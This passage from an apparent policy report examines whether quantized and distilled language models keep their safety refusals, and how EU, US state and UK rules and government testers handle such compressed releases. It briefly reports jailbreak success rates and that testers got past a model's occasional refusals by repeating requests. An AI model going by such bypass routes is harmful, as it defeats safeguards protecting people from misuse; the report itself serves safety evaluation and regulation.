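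Other studies make it unlikely that AWQ generally stops models from refusing harmful requests. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at 16 bits, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ, using six AI models to judge about 322,000 answers. In seven of the nine models, the share of successful attacks at 4 bits stayed the same or fell. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model before quantization, where the share rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

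Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found that the quantization method that best preserves safety depends on the model. On their test of 1,067 difficult questions, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers 93.1% of the time, compared with 93.3% with the 4-bit method QUIK and 89.5% with AWQ. Mistral 7B did better with AWQ (83.1%) than with QUIK (76.4%), and the original scored 84.8%. They also had five language experts rate some of Llama's answers, and the ratings again showed almost no loss of safety with QUIK. A later version of the study covers 66 quantized variants and, according to Kaya's summary, still finds no method that is consistently safest.

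*Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantization method it examined weakened safety, though quantization-aware training did less damage than post-training quantization. This is some evidence that developers can protect a model's refusals by training it for low precision.

A study of 16 models by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) may help explain why results vary so much. According to Kaya's summary, quantization narrows the margin between a model's chosen answer and the alternatives, more for some kinds of decision than others, rather than only adding random noise. Borderline refusals would then be the first to turn into compliance. That fits the doubling of successful attacks in SmolLM3-3B, though it doesn't explain why Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious.

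### What this means for official builds

Neither study tested any of the official 4-bit builds discussed earlier. Kaya converted every build from the 16-bit weights and lists developers' own quantization-aware training as outside the study's scope. Kadadekar's project made its own AWQ and GPTQ builds with default settings and ran GGUF files in Ollama. Both studies used Llama 3.2 models that Meta also publishes in 4-bit versions, but those versions use SpinQuant or QLoRA, which neither study tested.

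These studies therefore do not show that Meta's 4-bit Llama 3.2 1B has lost 40 points of its refusal rate, nor does Q4_K_M's good performance show that Google's Gemma builds are safe. Quantization-aware training may preserve refusals better than the methods in these studies. But a developer that relies on the original model's safety results needs a reason to expect the copy to behave the same way, and neither a similar perplexity nor the number of bits provides one.

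The side-by-side test outlined for Gemma would provide direct evidence, especially if it included an 8-bit copy as a control and ran every version on the same software. Even a thorough comparison of small models needs little equipment. Kaya's experiments included dozens of builds and controls and took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory.

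## European Union rules for quantized and distilled models

The European Union doesn't generally require anyone to test the safety of a model's 4-bit copy, even though the original's safety results are weak evidence about the copy. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires safety evaluations only for the most powerful models. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, treats a developer's own quantized version as the same model. Outsiders who quantize a model almost never use enough computing power for the Act's duties to apply to them.

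### Duties of model providers

The rules concern "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other people's products. The provider is the person or company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies even if the model is free to download or the provider is based outside the EU.

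A provider's duties depend mainly on how much computation went into training the model, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than roughly 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Models in this category match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and their effects on public health or security, for example, could spread widely. The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the category, and a provider can argue that its model doesn't belong there.

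The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the resulting duties:

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
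| Model evaluations, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation must include the model's evaluation results, but only the systemic-risk duties require evaluations to meet a particular standard. The provider gives this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, on request, but doesn't have to publish it. A provider could therefore comply fully with the Act without publishing any safety results for a 4-bit version.

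The open-source exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment, and the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on the model's use. The Commission rules out licences with extra conditions for companies above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 has such a condition, at 700 million monthly users, so Meta probably can't rely on the exemption for that model. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such condition.

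The published information on use must cover the model's capabilities and limitations. A provider could state there that its safety results come from the 16-bit version, but the Commission doesn't ask for this.

### Quantized versions from the same provider

The European Commission's guidelines name distillation and quantization as techniques that make it hard to tell whether two versions are separate models. The Commission therefore defines a model broadly, so that its lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and anything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, is part of the same model. Under this definition, Google's 4-bit version of Gemma 3 and Meta's SpinQuant version of Llama 3.2 1B each count as the same model as the original.

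In the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider's own modifications could create a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts, *EU Commission* (2025). In the final version, the provider's modifications never create a new model, even if they include fine-tuning. A provider therefore doesn't need a new set of documents for a quantized release, but it has to keep the existing ones up to date. The guidelines don't specify what an update for a 4-bit version should contain.

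For models with systemic risk, the same definition supports testing. The provider has to assess and reduce risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. Publishing a 4-bit version could well be such a decision. But the Commission wants the measures to be proportionate to the risk, so a provider could argue that a few benchmarks on the quantized weights are enough, or that the original model's results already cover them.

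The definition may also postpone deadlines. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this transition period to the model's entire lifecycle. Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 all came out before the cut-off, so a new 4-bit version of Gemma 3 would presumably have the 2027 deadline too, even if Google published it a year after the rules took effect. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the cut-off, so the later deadline does not apply to that model.

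### Copies made by outsiders

When someone other than the original provider modifies a model, the Commission considers them the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it considers whether their further training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Outsiders who can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train use a substitute threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. For a large model below the systemic-risk line, this can be far stricter than the normal threshold.

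For most models, crossing the threshold only requires the new provider to document its own modification and the data used for it. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modified model is legally presumed to have it too, and the new provider takes on the full set of duties, including evaluations.

The Commission justifies this last rule by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such an extensive modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that a provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes and should include them in its own risk assessment. Quantization is very easy to foresee, since volunteers often publish 4-bit copies of a new model soon after its release. On this reading, a company that releases the weights of a systemic-risk model should consider how the model behaves at 4 bits, even if it never publishes a 4-bit version itself.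 The Commission doesn't state this conclusion explicitly.

### The compute for quantizing Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2

For ordinary language models, the Commission accepts the estimate

C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where C is the number of operations, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

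Google trained Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴.

This training compute is more than 20 times the threshold for general-purpose models but less than a quarter of the threshold for systemic risk. Unless the Commission separately designates the model as posing systemic risk, the Act does not require Google to evaluate the risks of either the 16-bit or the 4-bit version.

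An outsider who repeated Google's quantization-aware training of about 5,000 steps would use far less compute than the threshold, which is a third of 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 7.6 × 10²³. Google doesn't give the number of tokens per step. If it was one million, the run would cover 5 billion tokens and take about 8.1 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 0.1% of the threshold. Running the original model alongside to supply the target probabilities would raise this to about 0.14%. The conclusion hardly depends on the assumed one million, because the run would reach the threshold only if each step used more than 900 million tokens.

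Meta's figures for Llama 3.2 1B allow a similar comparison in GPU hours. The original took 370,000 hours, and a third of that is about 123,000. The table treats each method as if an outsider had used it:

| Modification | Compute used | One third of the original's | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, quantization-aware training | 8.1 × 10²⁰ operations | 7.6 × 10²³ operations | 0.1% |
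| Llama 3.2 1B, QLoRA | 1,300 GPU hours | 123,000 GPU hours | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SpinQuant | 1.7 GPU hours | 123,000 GPU hours | 0.001% |
| Either model, plain rounding | No training | As above | 0% |

Low-precision arithmetic does not change these shares, because the Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision. Plain rounding involves no training, so it can never reach the threshold, no matter how much it changes the model's refusals.

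### Whether the teacher's compute counts

DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary for clients, gives a stricter reading. It states that distilled and quantized versions "must take into account" the compute used to create the original model. Under this reading, a small version of a large general-purpose model would always be a general-purpose model too.

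The Commission's text supports, although not explicitly, treating a provider's own quantized version as the same model, with the same classification as the original. Under the annex to the guidelines, developers who start from existing weights should also count the compute used to produce those weights when they check for systemic risk. This rule seems to cover a 4-bit copy, since it starts from the original's weights.

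The annex contradicts the law firm on distillation. In it, the European Commission says developers need not count the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. They must count the compute used to generate training data with another model, including answers they discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible.

An invented case shows how much depends on this. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and puts it well above the systemic-risk line. The company then trains a student with 8 billion weights from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, using the teacher's probabilities as the target:

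| Item | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 0.05 × 10²⁵ |
| Running the teacher on the same text | 0.80 × 10²⁵ |
| Total under the annex | 0.85 × 10²⁵ |
| Training the teacher | 3.60 × 10²⁵ |
| Total under DLA Piper's reading | 4.45 × 10²⁵ |

The student model stays just below the threshold under the annex, even if the company counts the compute the teacher model used on the training text. The law firm's reading would put the student far above the threshold, and the company would then have evaluation duties under the presumption.

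The company might still have those duties, however. The Commission also names distillation in its passage on the lifecycle, which treats a provider's later development of a model as the same model. If the student counts as a later stage of the teacher, it shares the teacher's systemic-risk status regardless of its own compute, but if it counts as a separate model because it had its own pre-training run, the annex applies. It is unclear from the guidelines which reading is right, and the answer affects the small models that companies sell alongside their largest ones.

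DeepSeek's distilled models fit the lifecycle rule even less well. Their weights come from pre-training runs by Alibaba and Meta, not from R1's, so DeepSeek is an outside modifier of Qwen and Llama. Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, a third of which is 5 trillion. To reach that in one pass, DeepSeek's 800,000 training samples would each need more than 6 million tokens, far more than ordinary reasoning examples contain. By the one-third test, DeepSeek therefore isn't the provider of the 70B student under the Act. Meta isn't responsible for DeepSeek's changes either, so it seems nobody has a duty to document how distillation affected the model's refusals.

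### The Code of Practice

The guidelines specify which models and companies the duties apply to. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, describes how to fulfil those duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way. The European Commission warns that these companies may receive more requests for information, including detailed questions about changes made to a model over its lifecycle.

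The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Before release, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment and sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report must describe the versions of the model that are or will be available, including any differences in their risks and safeguards. This would include any quantized version, but a company that hasn't tested the 4-bit weights may not know of any differences to describe.

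A signatory has to update the report when it has good reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The chapter gives the example of a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities (how it tends to behave). If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the changed model. A large loss of refusals through quantization could qualify. But Kadadekar found that quality scores can miss such a loss, so the company would need to test refusals first to know whether it must do a new assessment. The chapter also provides for lighter evaluations between the full ones, at points the company defines, which could include the completion of a quantized build.

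Companies can save work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. They decide this separately for each systemic risk. The conditions are roughly these:

1. The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
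3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

A model that meets these conditions doesn't need, for example, evaluations by independent outside experts for that risk. The route resembles the argument that a stronger model's dangerous-capability results cover a weaker one, and it suits a smaller distilled model well. A quantized version would usually meet the benchmark condition, since rounding rarely makes a model more capable. The condition about known differences is weaker protection, because a company would have to take a drop in refusals into account only if it had measured one. It is also unclear whether a developer's own 4-bit version needs this route, since the Commission regards that version as the same model.

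The Code's Transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form for all signatories, whether or not their models pose systemic risk. A provider lists the publicly available versions that the form covers and gives the model's size as a number of weights. Quantization doesn't change that number, so the size entry is the same for a 4-bit version and a 16-bit one. A provider can show the difference by naming each precision separately in the list of versions.

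### Enforcement and later changes

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to withdraw a model and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could evaluate a compressed version of a model even if the provider has published nothing about that version.

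The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August. One group of requests covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of these accounts mentions questions about quantized or distilled versions, although a question about monitoring after release could cover them.

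Most supervision may stay out of public view. The AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical talks with companies, according to an Office document summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Office expects to use its formal powers when those talks aren't enough.

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, is the largest amendment to the Act so far. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools, but no new duty to test compressed models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the Commission's guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another. These dates are probably errors rather than a sign that the guidelines have been replaced, since the article still gives 10²³ operations as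 the threshold for general-purpose models.

The postponed rules for high-risk systems could eventually lead to tests of some quantized models. From 2 December 2027, they apply to complete systems for uses such as recruitment or education. A company that sells a recruitment tool built on a 4-bit model will have to show that the tool itself meets the requirements, and tests of the 16-bit original alone would be weak evidence of that. An ordinary chatbot on a phone normally isn't a high-risk system, so these rules wouldn't apply to it.

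### Compute thresholds and cheap changes

The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. It chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily, even before training, and because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. Estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%. The threshold for outsiders who modify a model is set relative to the original model's compute. This treats small and large models alike, since the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model.

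The strongest practical argument for a high threshold is that so many people modify models. If making a 4-bit copy turned someone into a provider, thousands of volunteers would need a copyright policy and a summary of training data, even though their modification used no training data. Many would probably stop publishing their copies, and the rest would produce paperwork that doesn't cover refusals.

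The Commission permits two methods of estimating training compute, and they can put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold for general-purpose models. One unnamed model in the Commission's annex has the same 370,000 GPU hours as Llama 3.2 1B, and the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ operations from those hours. The other method is a formula based on the number of weights and training tokens. Meta gives about 1.2 billion weights and up to 9 trillion tokens for Llama 3.2 1B, so the formula yields only about 0.7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a tenth as many. Part of the gap may come from Meta's use of larger models as teachers, which takes GPU time but isn't counted in the formula.

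DLA Piper's more basic objection is that its lawyers have seen institutions quickly change what open models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets, with far less than a third of the original compute. Behaviour can change with even less compute. Plain rounding made Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B easier to misuse without any training, and NVIDIA's fine-tuning made gpt-oss-20b much more willing to answer harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. The Commission could still count such cases, because the one-third threshold is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the model has changed significantly. But it expects few modifications to count at present, and a lower refusal rate in a small model may not affect its "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

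Lowering the one-third threshold would therefore add little safety testing for most of the compressed models people use. An outsider who became the provider of a 4-bit Gemma 3 would have to document the quantization but not test the result, because the Act doesn't require Google to test the original either. Whether these models must be tested depends instead on the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The one-third threshold matters more for open models above 10²⁵ operations, because an outsider can modify one with little compute and not have to evaluate the result. Whether anyone then checks the modified model depends on how seriously the original provider takes its duty to foresee what others will do with the weights.

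## United States and United Kingdom: state laws and government testing

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. California's law requires a report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but it is unclear from that phrase whether a 4-bit copy counts. New York's legislature first included a clause that explicitly covered distilled models, then removed it. Government testers in the US and the UK have evaluated several large open models, usually without publishing the precision of the version they tested. The main exception is a US evaluation from July 2026, which measured refusals on an 8-bit version.

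### Which models the state laws cover

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That threshold is ten times the EU's for systemic risk. New York adopted California's approach when it amended its law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Gemma 3 27B took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2% of the threshold, so neither law requires Google to report on that model at any precision. A California Assembly committee's analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" for developers that use an extraordinarily high amount of computing power.

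Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they must publish and follow a frontier AI framework. This document describes how a company handles catastrophic risk.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon. Harm from publicly accessible information doesn't count. The laws are therefore mainly about dangerous capabilities. A 4-bit copy could help with twice as many ordinary scams as the original without meeting this definition.

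### A 4-bit release under California's law

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as Goodwin quotes the law. The developer can publish the report at the same time as the model, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

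Suppose a large company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes the 16-bit weights with a transparency report. If it publishes its own 4-bit version three months later, does it need a second report?

The company could argue that it doesn't. The 4-bit version has the same number of weights and the same intended uses as the original, and quantizing the original takes almost no additional compute. The law addresses catastrophic risk, and rounding is unlikely to make the model better at designing weapons.

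A regulator could reply that rounding changes almost every weight. If the company relies on refusals to keep the model from helping with attacks, a change in refusals changes one of its safeguards. Kaya found that refusals shifted in both directions. Whether such a change is "substantial" may depend on its size, which the company would learn only by testing the 4-bit version.

The requirement names no technique, so it can be read to include or exclude the 4-bit version. A clause exempting changes in numerical precision would exclude that version, however much its behaviour had changed.

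A distilled model with its own weights and training run looks more like a new model than a modified version of its teacher. It would then need a report only if it were a frontier model itself, and small distilled models rarely come close to 10²⁶ operations.

The developer also has a reporting duty after release, but it begins only once something has gone wrong. Morrison Foerster notes that the developer must report a critical safety incident involving its frontier models to California's emergency office within 15 days. If a 4-bit version caused such an incident, the developer could hardly argue that this version was a different model, because it relied on the original model's transparency report when releasing it.

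### Distilled models in New York's law

The version of New York's AI safety bill that the legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered some distilled models. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the bill's two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs. The second was a model made by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model, if its own computing costs exceeded $5 million.

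An invented case shows how this would have worked. A company has a teacher with 1 trillion weights, which it trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. It then trains a student with 8 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, with the teacher's probabilities as the target. The costs assume that a graphics processor carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $2 per hour:

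| Item | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 0.05 × 10²⁵ | $0.7 million |
| Running the teacher on the same text | 2.00 × 10²⁵ | $27.8 million |
| Total | 2.05 × 10²⁵ | $28.4 million |

Under the 2025 version, the student would have been a frontier model if the cost of running the teacher counted, but not if only the cost of its own training did. Under the amended law, it is below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations either way, because training the student and running the teacher together total about a fifth of that.

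Cooley reports that the amendments removed the cost threshold and the distillation clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) also describes the final definition as California's. A distilled model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train would still meet the general definition. But lawmakers considered covering smaller distilled models and decided against it, so a regulator would find it hard to argue that the law covers them.

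The old clause would not have covered most 4-bit versions either, because plain rounding isn't distillation. Google's quantization-aware training for Gemma 3 did use the original model's probabilities as a target, which is a form of distillation, but at the rates above, a run of that size costs a few thousand dollars, far below $5 million.

New York's law probably raises the same question as California's about the 4-bit release in the earlier example, because the amendments replaced much of its text with California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services could settle the question, since it can make rules under the Act, according to Pozza, Scott and White. They also note that developers have 72 hours to disclose an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

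### Illinois's audits

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Like California's law, it requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The report covers information such as a model's supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use, which would usually be the same for a 16-bit model and its 4-bit version. According to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a developer can provide this information in a system card or model card. The card on the download page of a 4-bit release could therefore also be the legally required report.

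Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, these are the assessments a company carries out under its own framework. If the framework calls for tests of the 16-bit model only, the company has no separate results to summarise for the 4-bit version. It could then carry over the 16-bit model's results to the 4-bit version in the document the law requires.

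What Illinois adds is an annual audit by an independent third party, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as an examination of the developer's compliance. The auditor doesn't have to test the model. For the 4-bit release, the outcome would depend on what the company has promised:

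| Commitment in the company's framework | What an auditor could find if the company tested only the 16-bit weights |
|---|---|
| "We assess every set of weights we publish." | The company broke its commitment |
| "We assess each new model before release." | Unclear, because the company can treat the 4-bit version as the same model |
| "We assess the 16-bit version of each new model." | The company kept its commitment |

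Model cards don't show whether a developer ran a test without publishing the result, but an auditor with access to internal records could still check. The Illinois law sets requirements for this access and for publishing the audit's results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions further rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

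Employees are another possible source. Large developers in Illinois must maintain an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. An engineer who knew that a company had skipped a promised test of the 4-bit weights could report it through this process.

### Which models government testers chose

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called CAISSI, is part of NIST, the US government's standards agency. Its first large study of Chinese models, from September 2025, covered DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* does not mention any of the six distilled versions of R1. But the American models used for comparison included GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, and gpt-oss, which has 4-bit weights.

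CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, measures how well the two models carry out cyberattacks.

Neither institute's account lists a compressed version that it tested alongside the original. How they choose models helps explain this. The White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and UK AISI selected the two models as candidates for the most capable open model in its field. A compressed copy will rarely be a candidate, though these criteria don't forbid testing one.

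Testers who choose models by capability can miss the ones people run. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek models rose by nearly 1,000% after January 2025, but doesn't break the figure down by model. R1 is far too large for an ordinary computer, so people who ran "DeepSeek" on a laptop most likely had one of the distilled models. NIST found that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, but that result doesn't apply to the distilled models.

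### Hosts and precision

Because hosts can lower a model's precision, readers need to know both who ran it and at what precision. In July 2026 the two institutes also published a joint study of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The six evaluations compare as follows:

| Evaluation | Who ran the open models | Precision stated |
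|---|---|---|
| CAISI, three DeepSeek models (2025) | CAISI, from local weights | Not in NIST's announcement |
| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | Not stated | No |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | CAISI, on rented cloud processors | No |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 (2026) | CAISI, on its own cloud servers | Yes, 8-bit (FP8) |
| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro (2026) | Not the models' developers | No |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 (2026) | Not stated | No |

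The information on the first DeepSeek study comes from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, which reports that CAISI ran the model weights locally instead of using the companies' services. On its Kimi K2 Thinking page, CAISI refers readers to its longer DeepSeek report for the methods.

The missing information about precision matters less for some models. Moonshot published Kimi K2 Thinking with 4-bit expert weights, so if CAISI ran the official files, it tested a 4-bit model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro reportedly also had 4-bit precision built into its training. For that model, CAISI (2026) gives the processor types, the settings and a check of the set-up that reproduced one of DeepSeek's own benchmark scores, but it omits the precision, which would have taken one more line to report.

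The Kimi K3 study is harder to interpret. The institutes published their results on 23 July, before Moonshot had released the weights, so they could not have downloaded the model. They say they ran only selected tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3’s hosting setup", which they do not describe. Anyone who later downloads K3 has to assume that the institutes tested the same weights.

UK AISI says in a footnote that it didn't use the developers' own services for the open models. It may have run them itself or paid another company to do so. The choice matters because some commercial hosts' versions of Llama gave different answers from Meta's published weights.

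### How much precision matters for capability results

For the conclusions that these studies draw about capability, a missing precision probably does little harm. CAISI combines a model's benchmark scores into one estimate. It assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On the scale in the V4 Pro study, a 200-point increase triples the odds of success. If quantization lowered a model's success rate on a task of medium difficulty from 50% to 47%, the odds would fall from 1 to 0.89, a loss of about 22 points. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score at 800, plus or minus 28 points, so a loss of that size would be hard to detect. It would also barely affect the finding that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models.

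UK AISI found the two open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. It thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open models, because it made no special effort to bring out their full abilities. If a host had compressed the weights, that could have added to the underestimate.

Precision is also only one of many settings that affect scores. In CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own evaluation and 24% in the joint study a few days later. The difference could be due to chance or a change in the set-up. The joint study doesn't state the precision used, so readers can't rule out precision as a cause.

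### Refusals in the 8-bit GLM-5.2

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights. It chose the FP8 version over the 16-bit one because a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, suggested that Z.ai itself serves FP8 to its users. CAISI warns that tests through a company's service could give different results, especially for safeguards.

CAISI then ran behavioural safety tests on this quantized version:

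- **Cyber requests.** CAISI sent 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them in both cases.
- **Attack development.** In ten ExploitBench tasks, where the model works step by step with software tools, it never refused.
- **Biology.** It answered sensitive questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones.

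Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own. A government tester supplied safety figures for a quantized version of this model and named the precision, which Google and Meta did not do for their 4-bit chat models.

CAISI checked the effect of quantization less thoroughly. To verify that quantization "does not significantly degrade performance", it reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, and on a mathematics competition. Neither test measures refusals. The comparison is also only a rough check on capability. CAISI's GPQA score of 91.4% has an error of 2.0 points, apparently one standard error, so a loss of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

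Kaya's 8-bit copies showed no significant shift in refusals, which is somewhat reassuring, but this result can't substitute for a test of FP8. Those copies rounded weights to evenly spaced values, while FP8 values are closer together near zero and further apart for large weights. In the most common FP8 format, rounding can change a large weight by up to about 6%.

CAISI could have sent its prompts to the 16-bit version as well, but 30 cyber requests would have been too few to show a moderate change. If the 16-bit model had refused 27 of the requests and the FP8 version 24, the refusal rate would have fallen by 10 percentage points. But if only three answers had changed, all three would still go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. NIST's AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing their results. For a comparison between two precisions,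 that would mean matching the answers prompt by prompt, as Kaya did.

Both institutes have a reason for not looking more closely at refusals in open models. UK AISI says anyone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. When V4 Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, UK AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times. CAISI likewise tested GLM-5.2's safeguards through prompting alone, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. The exact refusal rate matters mainly to companies that build the model into their own products.

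MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that NIST has asked whether private companies could host open models for CAISI's evaluations. If they did, CAISI would need the host to tell it what precision each model ran at in order to report which version it had tested.

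## Proposals to require safety tests of compressed releases

None of the laws discussed so far clearly requires a developer to test a 4-bit release separately from the original. Researchers have been asking for such tests since 2024, mostly by advising the people who compress or deploy models. The remedy that takes the least work is adding one sentence to a model card. Comparing a 4-bit build directly with its original takes a few hundred prompts for each type of request, which even a volunteer can run for a small model.

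### Calls for testing since 2024

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) scored compressed versions of three models with 13 billion weights from 0 to 100 on eight topics, such as toxicity, privacy and fairness. At 4 bits, no score for Llama 2 13B Chat fell by as much as 5 points, and its score for recognising immoral actions rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ. At 3 bits with GPTQ, however, its toxicity score fell by about 50 points, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only about 8.

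Hong and colleagues concluded that people should fully evaluate "heavily compressed" models before deploying them if the compression relied on a random sample of calibration text. This recommendation is narrower than a call to test every build. They mentioned calibration because, when they repeated the compression with three different random samples, some GPTQ scores varied by more than 5 points at 4 bits and by up to 15 at 3 bits. Two people using the same method and number of bits can therefore get builds that behave differently.

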